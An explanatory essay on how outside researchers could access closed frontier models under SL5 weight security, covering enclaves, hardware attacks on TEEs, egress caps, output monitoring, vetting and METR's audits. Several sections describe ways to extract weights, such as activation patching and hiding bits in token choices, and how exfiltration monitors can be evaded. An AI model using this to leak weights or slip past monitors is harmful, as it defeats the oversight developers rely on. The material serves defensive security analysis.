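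*Double Blind Evals* is a poor template for white-box research on the most valuable models, because the developer would have to run a program alongside its weights without being able to read all of the program. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers the objection that evaluators' work should be open to scrutiny, and suggests that an accreditation body might eventually approve evaluators. Accreditation would help guard against dishonest evaluators, but it would not help if a spy had infected an honest evaluator's laptop.

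A better compromise may be for the evaluator to disclose her code and hide only her test questions, because a general program that trains a probe reveals little about what she is looking for. At SL5, though, even this would break the draft standard's rule that staff screen all incoming data for attacks on the model, since staff couldn't read the questions.

### Describing an experiment instead of sending a program

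A developer can avoid running outsiders' programs. Researchers describe the experiment they want in a restricted language, and the developer's own software runs it.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic service, lets researchers experiment remotely on open-weight models that are too large for most universities to run. Researchers use a software library called NNsight to write instructions such as "run this prompt, add these numbers to the activations at layer 40, and return the answer". In NNsight's original design, the library records these steps as a graph of operations and sends the graph to NDIF, whose servers apply it to a shared copy of the model. NDIF's models are public, so it hasn't needed to prevent researchers from extracting the weights.

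A closed developer could adopt the same approach but allow fewer operations. The language might have no commands for opening files, using the network or reading parameters. The developer could also calculate how much data a request will return before running it, which is much harder with an ordinary program.

This may or may not satisfy the SL5 standard's rule that staff test and sign all code in a Weight Enclave, depending on what counts as code. Staff could sign the software that interprets the requests and treat each request as data, like a prompt. That would comply with the rule's wording but might defeat its purpose, because operations that are harmless individually can leak weights when combined.

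For example, many steps inside a model multiply a list of activations **x** by a matrix of weights **W**:

**y** = **Wx**

Suppose the language lets a researcher set the activations just before this step and read them just after it. If she sets the first number in **x** to 1 and all the others to 0, **y** is the first column of **W**. She can get the second column by moving the 1 to the second position, and so on. If **x** and **y** each have 8,192 numbers, 8,192 requests give her the whole matrix, or about 67 million weights. Setting and reading activations are standard methods in interpretability, and neither gives her access to the weight file.

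The developer could forbid researchers from setting activations on one side of a matrix and reading them on the other. It could also return only summaries. If each request returned a single number, such as a probe's score, the researcher would need at least 67 million requests to recover the same matrix, and the developer would notice. Neither rule guarantees safety, because a cleverer combination of requests might get around it.

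The SL5 standard's *Security Architecture Overview* calls these composition attacks and says that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. It considers merging steps into larger, pre-checked units, called fused kernels, a promising defence. This would not require new chips, but it might complicate the developer's software. A fused kernel might run the model up to layer 40, apply a probe and return only the score.

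A restricted language could therefore satisfy the wording and purpose of the rule for a modest set of standard experiments, such as probes, steering and switching off parts of the model, but probably not for exploratory research. Each operation added to the language gives staff more combinations to check, and a language that can express any experiment is as hard to approve as ordinary code.

The speed of the work is a separate problem. *INTCC* (2026) proposes a way to work interactively with data in a TEE. The user types commands in one part of the system, while the sensitive data stay in another part that the attestation covers. Outputs cross between them only through approved release functions. The system can also prove that the user followed the rules without revealing her workflow. This would suit interpretability researchers well, but the SL5 standard bans interactive coding in Weight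 Enclaves. Its drafters would have to decide whether a long series of small approved requests falls under the ban.

### Gaps in today's AI chips

The *Security Architecture Overview* calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine, taps the cables between chips, or physically attacks the hardware. Today's commercial chips do not meet this standard.

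One reason is that the AI chip relies on a different processor. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference distinguishes accelerators with native support for a trusted execution environment (TEE) from designs that connect the accelerator to an enclave on the main processor. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's TEE, usually Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, to isolate memory and check code. An attacker who breaks that TEE can therefore undermine the Nvidia chip's protection without breaking the chip itself.

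Large models add another gap because they run on several chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell systems, found that a user can verify the main processor's TEE and the protected mode of each AI chip. The user cannot yet verify the software that manages the links between chips, or the tables that determine where data goes. The Google trial avoided this problem by using only one chip, which would not be possible with the largest models.

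The weights are also unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's system controls which programs may read that memory, but encrypting it would slow every calculation too much. This memory is in the same package as the processor, so it is harder to tap than memory modules that plug into a circuit board. A well-equipped state laboratory might still be able to tap it, which is presumably why the SL5 standard calls for tamper protection for this memory.

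The standard identifies Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a possible approach. The design doesn't require users to trust the main processor, and it attests the order in which tasks run, which could also help against composition attacks.

### How researchers have broken TEEs

The security guarantees of commercial TEEs also exclude physical attacks. This exclusion used to seem minor because earlier research had estimated that the equipment for tapping a server's memory cost around $170,000.

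In October 2025, two teams did it for much less with attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM, which used small devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked on an older type of memory, but another attack that month extended the method to the newer type in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that hobbyists could build from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its software.

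TEE.fail extracted a key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Intel's system uses that key to vouch for attestations, so the researchers could then sign false reports for any machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work on an AI chip with no TEE protection. A developer that relied on such a report could send its weights to an attacker's unprotected computer.

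*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. A fix would require changes to the processor, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one as unrealistic.

DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, exploits a different weakness. The memory encryption keeps data confidential but cannot verify that they are current (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). The researchers' device discards some updates to memory, so the processor continues with old data. On Intel's system, they used this to forge attestations. Earlier devices for the newer memory were bulky and forced the server to slow down, but DDRop's is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

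Intel's reply to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not fix the encryption in existing processors. These replies are consistent with what both companies had promised, but they leave the server's owner entirely responsible for protecting it physically.

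Other attacks need no physical access, which makes them more useful to a foreign hacker. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret that attestation relies on from an older generation of AMD processors using software alone. With *Mior* (2026), an attacker who controls the host software of an AMD machine can read and change an enclave's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL*, reported alongside Mior in The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), recovers data from AMD enclaves through traces left in the processor's cache. Software updates can sometimes close such holes, but they must be installed before an attacker exploits them.

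A valid attestation also does not guarantee that data reaches the enclave the user checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert the connection, so that the user checks a genuine enclave but sends encrypted data to a different, compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks.

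### Who should have the machine?

To protect the weights from physical attacks, the developer should keep the enclave in its own guarded building, where a thief would first have to get someone inside. If the developer instead sends encrypted weights to an enclave at an evaluation institute or a shared cloud company, anyone who can briefly open the server there might extract them.

An auditor who distrusts the developer would want the server out of the developer's control. A developer could open its own server, forge an attestation, and run the audit on a better-behaved model than the one it claims to be running. The developer's physical access poses no theft risk, but it would be the main threat to the audit. The ICML paper describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, to persuade more developers to take part, but on present hardware somebody must control the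 server in each of them.

The parties could share control of the machine. An auditor could inspect a server, record the identities of its chips, and fit it with tamper-evident seals inside the developer's building. Chuang and colleagues describe a related measure under way in some blockchain projects, where users accept attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure places. This prevents an attacker from using a key stolen from another machine, though it doesn't fix the processors themselves.

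### What if the signatures themselves fail?

Attestation relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key should be able to make. According to ANSSI, the system stays secure only while the algorithms are sound, the implementation is correct and the keys stay secret. TEE.fail broke the secrecy of the keys. A mathematical weakness in the algorithms would let an attacker forge attestations without physical access to a server.

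Intel's and AMD's attestations currently use elliptic-curve signatures, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. Newer post-quantum standards are meant to replace these with signatures designed to withstand such computers. Breaking the signatures would not automatically expose an enclave's memory, which the processor encrypts with a different kind of algorithm.

Even so, the possibility of such a weakness is a reason for developers not to rely on attestation alone to protect the weights. A forged signature is useful only while some system still accepts it, so a developer can limit the damage by switching algorithms in time. The risk lasts longer for encrypted weights sent over a network, because a spy who recorded the transfer could decrypt it years later if the method used to agree on the encryption key turns out to be weak. By then, though, the model may have lost most of its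 value.

Many companies have begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, but attestation may take longer to replace because parts of it are built into the chips. Until then, a developer could avoid some of the risk by moving weights and keys on physical media within its own facility, where it can check directly which machine receives them.

### Which level can a TEE support?

ANSSI concludes that TEEs add useful protection but are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks. It advises users who face that threat to run TEEs on dedicated hardware in a place they control. It also notes that the security claims of TEEs assume an honest manufacturer and supply chain, so they don't cover some of the methods available to the attackers SL5 is meant to withstand.

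Other assessments are more favorable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that TEEs for evaluation were one to four years away but might require new chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expects secure infrastructure to allow more meaningful outside scrutiny with limited loss of security. These views are compatible with ANSSI's if the infrastructure includes much more than a TEE.

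RAND has not rated the following set-ups, so the levels are rough judgements based on its definitions and the known attacks. Each level assumes that the rest of the system meets it and that the experiments go through a restricted interface.

| Where the TEE runs | Who could still defeat it | Highest plausible level |
|---|---|---|
| On a shared cloud machine, as the main defence | A technician with a cheap device, or a hacker who controls the host software and knows a flaw | SL2 |
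| On dedicated machines in the developer's guarded data centre, with remote access for researchers | A state that combines a break-in over the network with a new flaw, or recruits staff | SL3 |
| On dedicated machines in a guarded, air-gapped facility | A state that gets people, devices or altered chips inside | SL4 |
| In the same facility, with chips that meet the SL5 standard | A state with methods unknown to the public | Possibly SL5 |

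A TEE alone does not reach SL3, because SL3 has to withstand insiders with real access, such as a data-centre technician with $1,000 of equipment. SL4 is plausible in an air-gapped facility because most of the known attacks become much harder. An attacker can't reach the host software from the internet, and guards and searches make it difficult to install a device.

A present-day TEE would not count as one of the eight independent layers that RAND wants at SL5 if the attacker has physical access. Suppose a spy has a 10% chance of getting past the guards and a 10% chance of breaking the TEE. If the two defences were independent, the spy would succeed 1% of the time. But if anyone who gets past the guards can also break the TEE, the chance is 10%, the same as without the TEE. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise calls research into tamper-proofing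 essential before TEEs can resist attackers with unsupervised physical access. A TEE can still count as a layer against someone who controls only the host software.

The air gap that makes the TEE much stronger also prevents the researcher from connecting to it. She could still work remotely by sending her experiment as a file in a restricted language. Staff would check the file, carry it across the gap, run it and bring back the approved result, perhaps a day or a week later. This would suit the probe in the earlier example, where the code is simple and the result is 3,000 scores, but it would be very slow for a researcher who needs to see each result before choosing her next step.

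Staff could bring back the attestation with the result, since it is a small file. If the attestation included a fingerprint of the weights, the researcher could check at home that her experiment had run on the model described in the company's safety report. She would no longer have to trust an employee about that, but she would still have to trust that nobody at the company had opened the server.

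## Can a limit on outgoing data prevent theft and still let results out?

Guards, air gaps and hardware enclaves are meant to keep an attacker away from the weights. A cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, is meant to keep an attacker who has already reached the weights from sending them out. It relies on the difference in size between a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes, and most research findings, which take up kilobytes. If the only cable out of a building is slow enough, an attacker who controls every computer inside would still need years to send the weights out, while a researcher could send her results in minutes.

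A cap also limits how much of the weights a hostile experiment can leak by hiding pieces of them in its results. The cap works however well the pieces are hidden, because it depends only on the amount of data sent out.

### The numbers for a two-terabyte model

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters at one byte each, so its weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them out would take about 185 days at 1 megabit per second, or about 550 years at 10 megabytes a day.

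Ten megabytes is about 4,000 pages of plain text, enough for most findings. In the earlier example, where a probe scored 3,000 transcripts, the 12 kilobytes of scores would use about a thousandth of a day's allowance. A hostile experiment would need a week to send out one matrix of 67 million weights, and the model has about 30,000 times as many weights.

Raw activations, by contrast, would quickly exceed the limit. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,384 two-byte values per token, a single token generates 3.3 megabytes of activations. A researcher limited to 10 megabytes a day could export the activations for three tokens each day. The activations for a million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, come to 3.3 terabytes, which is more than the weights and would take about 900 years to export.

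A cap high enough to let those activations out in a month would also let the weights out in 18 days. A useful cap can leave room for summaries of a model's internals, but not for large sets of raw internals.

### Who has adopted or proposed a cap?

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its ASL-3 protections, a set of measures against sophisticated attackers other than states. The controls help detect a theft in progress, which would create unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until getting the weights out unnoticed would be very difficult even for a thief who had broken into much of its network. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn what data was leaving its internal systems.

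The announcement gives no figure for the egress limits. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated that October, promises protections at least as rigorous as the ASL-3 ones, but it says the specific tools may change and doesn't mention egress limits by name. The limits are probably still in place, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

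RAND gives example figures. At SL3, one way to let researchers run their own code beside the weights is to cap total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable would limit all continuous connections combined to perhaps 5% a year. For the 2-terabyte model, these limits are 20 and 100 gigabytes a year. The SL4 limit is higher because it must cover everything that leaves, including answers to customers. RAND says more research is needed to set the SL4 limit accurately.

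RAND's SL5 limit is looser still. It allows up to 50 gigabytes a month of reviewed exports from the isolated network, though each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The SL4 cap on continuous connections still applies.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a physical cap on data leaving each Weight Enclave, so that theft stays infeasible even if nobody detects the attempt. The standard assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and requires other controls where this isn't true. It lets each company set the threshold, and still lists the right figure among its *Open Questions*.

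Data that leaves an enclave enters the rest of the air-gapped SL5 Network, so a thief would still have to get it across another boundary. A researcher could also keep files there that she is not allowed to take home. Transfers too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, which are a target because one drive can hold as much data as the capped connection would take centuries to carry.

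### How a thief could get by with less data

The 550-year figure assumes a thief needs every byte. RAND points out that models still perform fairly well with four bits per weight, which would halve the size of this model. Many large models also consist of specialised sub-networks, and RAND suggests that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit version would be 250 gigabytes, an eighth of the original.

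Distillation may need even less data. Anthropic's allegation against three Chinese companies involved 16 million exchanges. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, the answers would total 64 gigabytes. The cap would therefore delay distillation much less than copying the weights.

The table shows how long each of these would take to leave. The percentages refer to the full 2 terabytes.

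| Cap | All the weights (2 TB) | Four-bit version (1 TB) | A quarter of that (250 GB) | Answers for distillation (64 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND, SL5 exports) | 3.3 years | 20 months | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 5% a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| 1% a year (RAND, SL3 research code) | 100 years | 50 years | 12.5 years | 3 years |
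| 10 MB a day | 550 years | 270 years | 68 years | 18 years |

RAND therefore advises companies to set the cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. For this model, the effective size would be 200 gigabytes or less, so the SL4 limit would fall to about 27 megabytes a day and the SL3 limit to about 5 megabytes. A cap of 10 megabytes a day is strict but in line with RAND's advice.

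A cap must also limit the total output across all accounts and sites. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each get 1 gigabyte of output a month, with quotas for at most 50 accounts. If attackers controlled all 50 accounts, they could take 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30% of the 2-terabyte model and far above RAND's 1% example. The same problem arises when a company keeps copies of the weights at several sites. If 20 sites each had a cap of 5% a year, an attacker with access to all of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

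No practical cap on outgoing data can stop the theft of small secrets. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and a description of a new training method could fit on a few pages. RAND notes that a model's architecture is much easier to steal than its weights, since an engineer can memorize it. A stolen key can be as valuable as the weights if the thief already has an encrypted copy of them, for example from a backup. The cap then doesn't protect the weights, because only the key still has to get out.

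A network cap also can't stop someone from walking out with a drive or replacing the device that enforces the limit. The cap could still work after every other digital defence has failed, but it depends on guards to prevent these physical attacks.

### Do rate limits work?

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said companies could adopt them without much effect on legitimate use. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

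Each side seems to be right about a different kind of system. A company that sells access to its model has to send out a lot of text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers' data centres often handle hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 200 gigabytes a day, output would equal the size of the 2-terabyte model every ten days and would use up a yearly cap of 5% of that size in half a day. For a popular commercial service, any cap low enough to stop theft would shut down most of the business.

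A system used only for research can manage with far less outgoing data. But a Weight Enclave may also have to run the model for the company's own staff, and the SL5 standard expects them to use it heavily to automate AI research. A billion tokens a day would be 4 gigabytes, and at that rate a thief could get the quarter-size copy out in about two months. The company's own use would then determine the cap, and outside researchers would add almost nothing to it.

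The company could instead build a separate enclave for researchers and cap its outgoing data at 10 megabytes a day. This would protect against a hostile experiment much better than running the experiment in the busy enclave. But it would also create another copy of the weights, which would need its own guards and security checks.

### Checking outputs for hidden weight data

If a strict cap isn't practical, a company can check whether its outputs contain hidden data. Suppose an attacker controls a server that runs the model. When either "big" or "large" would fit equally well in a sentence, the attacker's software picks "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answer looks normal, but an accomplice posing as a customer can read the bits and gradually assemble the weights.

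Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers by replaying some of them. A model usually picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt and seed, the model should produce the same text. The company records the seeds, and a separate trusted server replays a random sample of the answers. If a replayed token differs from the original, someone may have interfered.

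A mismatch between the server's output and the replay may also be harmless. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add them in a different order from the replay, which can change which token is picked when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an uncompromised server would have been to pick each token given the random seed, and flag the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, an attacker is limited to choices that look like rounding differences.

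With this method, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, an undetected theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by only a few months, so a stolen copy that takes 200 days to complete may have lost much of its value by then.

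The result assumes that the attacker has no side channels, cannot tamper with the checking server or the logs, and cannot predict which answers the company will check. A state might be able to violate any of these assumptions. Rinberg and colleagues present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5.

A patient attacker could also leak so little in each answer that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

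new score = old score × [1 + λ(A − q)]

Here, A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch too large to be a likely rounding difference, and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, an answer with a large mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of answers contain a large mismatch, as estimated, the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a large mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever triggers an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic resembles the data used to estimate q.

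Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the attacker did not know the seeds, the monitor caught every simulated attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seeds could change tokens only where the top two were almost tied, where honest mismatches also occur. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection in all 1,000 simulations, each 250 answers long, though monitoring more answers might have exposed the attack.

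At 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would leak the full 2-terabyte model in about six years, but the quarter-size copy in about nine months. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or 6,300 words. Like a cap, output checking therefore slows the theft of large files but lets small secrets through.

Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier plans, describes the prototype's purpose as detecting attackers who alter a model, not attackers who steal it. The two purposes are similar enough that one system might serve both. A member of Anthropic's security staff co-wrote both papers on hidden weight data.

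For outside research, replay helps only against a compromised server. If a researcher's own code hides weights in its results, an uncompromised server running the same code will produce the same results, so the check will pass. Preventing this kind of theft requires code review, a restricted interface or a cap on outgoing data.

### Which research fits under a strict cap?

The table shows how a cap of 10 megabytes a day would affect the kinds of research that involve the closed model. The sample sizes are illustrative, and the calculations assume 1,000 tokens per reply and four bytes per token.

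| Research type | What leaves | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 3,000 answers | 12 MB | A little over a day |
| Jailbreak tests by hand | 250 replies | 1 MB | 2 to 3 hours |
| Fine-tuning, with either the developer's or the researcher's training code | 3,000 replies of the altered model | 12 MB | A little over a day |
| Gradient-based attacks | 100 successful prompts and the replies | 0.5 MB | About an hour |
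| Probing, scores only | 3,000 scores | 12 KB | 2 minutes |
| Probing, compressed activations from one layer | 256 numbers for each of 3,000 transcripts | 3 MB | 7 hours |
| Editing internals | 3,000 pairs of replies, with and without the edit | 24 MB | 2 to 3 days |
| Exploratory interpretability, findings only | Charts and selected examples | A few MB | Less than a day |
| Exploratory interpretability, raw data | All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 900 years |
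| Audit of a developer who may cheat (AAL-4) | The auditors' report | A few MB | Less than a day |

Almost everything fits under the cap, including most white-box research, but researchers must decide what to measure before they export anything. One averaged but uncompressed set of activations per transcript, from a single layer, would take up 98 megabytes, or ten days of the allowance. Exporting the same data from all 100 layers would take 2.7 years. A researcher who exports one layer and later suspects that another matters more has to go back to the protected system.

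Sharing the data allowance also slows the work. If ten researchers divide it equally, the capability test takes 12 days instead of one, unless the evaluators score the answers inside and export only the scores. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically, but the evaluators then can't reread them outside to find out why the model failed.

Exploratory interpretability research is possible only inside the protected system, where the cap doesn't restrict what a researcher looks at. Some of her tools would have to stay there too. A sparse autoencoder with a million features, trained on one layer of this model, would take up about 66 gigabytes and take 18 years to export under the cap. Other scientists could read her conclusions but could check them with the same tool only if the company let them in too.

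The limit could also stop auditors from taking out the evidence behind an AAL-4 audit. Their report would easily fit within the limit, but the logs, training data and activations it relies on might not, in which case those files would have to stay in a building controlled by the company under suspicion. The auditors could take out cryptographic fingerprints of the files, which are only a few dozen bytes each. They could later use these to check whether the company had changed a file, but not to recover one it had deleted.

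## Can outside researchers be vetted and supervised without losing their independence?

A cap on outgoing data restricts the files a visitor can take, but not what she remembers or whom she secretly works for. A company that lets outsiders into the building therefore has to decide whom to trust and how closely to watch them, even though they have come to check the company's claims. If a bank chose its own inspectors, followed them around and edited their reports, it would keep its secrets well, but few people would believe the reports.

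### How the SL5 standard rates people

The SL5 standard sorts people into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access they have to protected models and critical infrastructure. The *Security Architecture Overview* calls the scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible in the private sector. The table compares the lowest and highest levels.

| | SenL-1 | SenL-5 |
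|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and with references |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of what the person does on restricted systems |
| Obligations | A standard non-disclosure agreement | Special protocols for the assets in the person's care, and restrictions after leaving the job |
| Repeat screening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |

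The screening intervals come from the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which also calls for a new screening when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turns up a cause for concern.

The two-person rule applies even to people rated SenL-5, the top level. They are not allowed to be alone in a Red Zone, and two people must authorise any critical operation on a protected model.

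The company could admit an outside researcher as an escorted visitor or put her through SenL-5 vetting. An escort makes sense for a two-week visit, while vetting makes more sense for a year-long stay, although she would need extra safeguards if she started work before the vetting was finished.

Both options let the company see the researcher's work. The escort sees what she does, and the monitoring records which files and layers she examines. This hardly matters to a scientist who trusts the company, but an auditor who suspects it of hiding something reveals her suspicions by what she examines. The restrictions that apply after a researcher leaves could also be a problem, because evaluators such as METR work with several competing developers. A rule written for departing engineers might keep METR's staff out of the next company's offices.

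The Task Force has not settled whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. A company can check a candidate's degree and interview her references, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files to find out whether one of those references works for a foreign service. The Task Force is therefore developing a second option, a formal partnership in which government investigators do the vetting. This would give the strongest assurance but might require new legislation.

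The draft's *Open Questions* also include how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. This matters a good deal for outside research because some leading evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, are abroad. Another open question is whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy law in Illinois and in California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters. California regulates background investigations and gives employees rights over the data employers hold about them, and Illinois requires consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans.

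Vetting also turns away honest people. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is a foreign agent, and that vetting rejects 80% of agents and 5% of honest applicants. It would then reject more than 60 honest people for every agent it stopped. These rates are invented, but screening for something rare tends to produce many more false positives than true ones. A company might reasonably accept this to protect its weights. The effect on research depends on who is rejected. If the honest people rejected are a random sample, the harm is small, but if most of them have family in China or a record of criticising the company, outside scrutiny will come from a narrower range of people as well as fewer of them.

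### Secure reading rooms

Physical supervision relies less on judging people's loyalty. Volkov and colleagues propose that auditors study models in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a secure room where officials read secret intelligence. It would work much like the isolated room that RAND suggests for SL3, where people may run any code but no device may enter or leave. The SCIF would also have armed guards, walls that block sound and radio signals, and regular searches for hidden devices. Visitors couldn't take out paper, which RAND would allow.

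This restricts what can leave the room without restricting the research itself, so exploratory work would suffer much less than under a fixed list of approved operations. Volkov and colleagues expect the rooms to be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, and suggest sharing existing SCIFs or setting up temporary ones. They leave the cost analysis to later work, including whether the inconvenience would slow auditors by 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten.

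Researchers working in a room at a university would also need a model to study. Keeping a copy of the weights there would create another site to defend against a state, while connecting the room to the developer by cable would make it part of the protected network. The SL5 standard could allow the cable, since remote offices may join the network if they follow all its rules. But the weights would stay in their enclave, where interactive coding would still be banned, so researchers would lose much of the freedom that makes the proposal attractive.

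Volkov and colleagues also suggest a softer measure, locked-down laptops that only identify the user and connect her to the company's systems. The laptops would have no USB or video ports, and the company could lock them remotely if the user behaved oddly. Volkov and colleagues argue that a screen and keyboard limit her to human reading and typing speed.

That holds for a human reader but not for a camera. An ordinary screen has about 2 million pixels. If a hostile program showed one bit per pixel and changed the picture 30 times a second, it would display 7.8 megabytes per second. Someone filming the screen at home could then record a 2-terabyte model in three days. Using 16 pixels per bit to keep the image legible would stretch this to seven weeks. A cap of 10 megabytes a day would prevent the theft but would also limit the laptop to little more than text. Inside a SCIF, the same screen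 is much safer because nobody should have a camera.

A reading room therefore protects the weights well if the searches work. It does not stop the visitor from learning things.

### What a visitor can carry in her head

Nobody can memorise two terabytes of model weights, but a determined visitor could memorise a 64-character encryption key, and almost anyone could remember the idea behind a new training method.

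Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted for the report rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

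Losses from leaked methods can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of methods could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five separate security levels for insights, which build on the levels for weights. A company may choose, for instance, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The top two insight levels include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication that few academics could accept and still do their jobs. So an outsider's work might be compatible with SL5 for weights but not with the corresponding level for insights.

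AI companies' main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what her work requires. This hardly hinders an interpretability researcher, but it does hinder an auditor who wants to know how fast the company's research is advancing, because she has to see much of what the company hides from its rivals.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR did that kind of audit at Anthropic in 2026. The terms of its access and the amount that readers could see both changed over the year.

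METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies held back nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions the report notes.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk from misaligned models, relying solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and METR kept all its conclusions. Even so, the review depended partly on evidence that readers couldn't see. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public risk report led the reviewers to think that the company's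 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers couldn't judge for themselves how much weaker.

The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see the unpublished material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

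Anthropic also gave the team company computers and desks, which is sensible because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses.

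The deepest access so far led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

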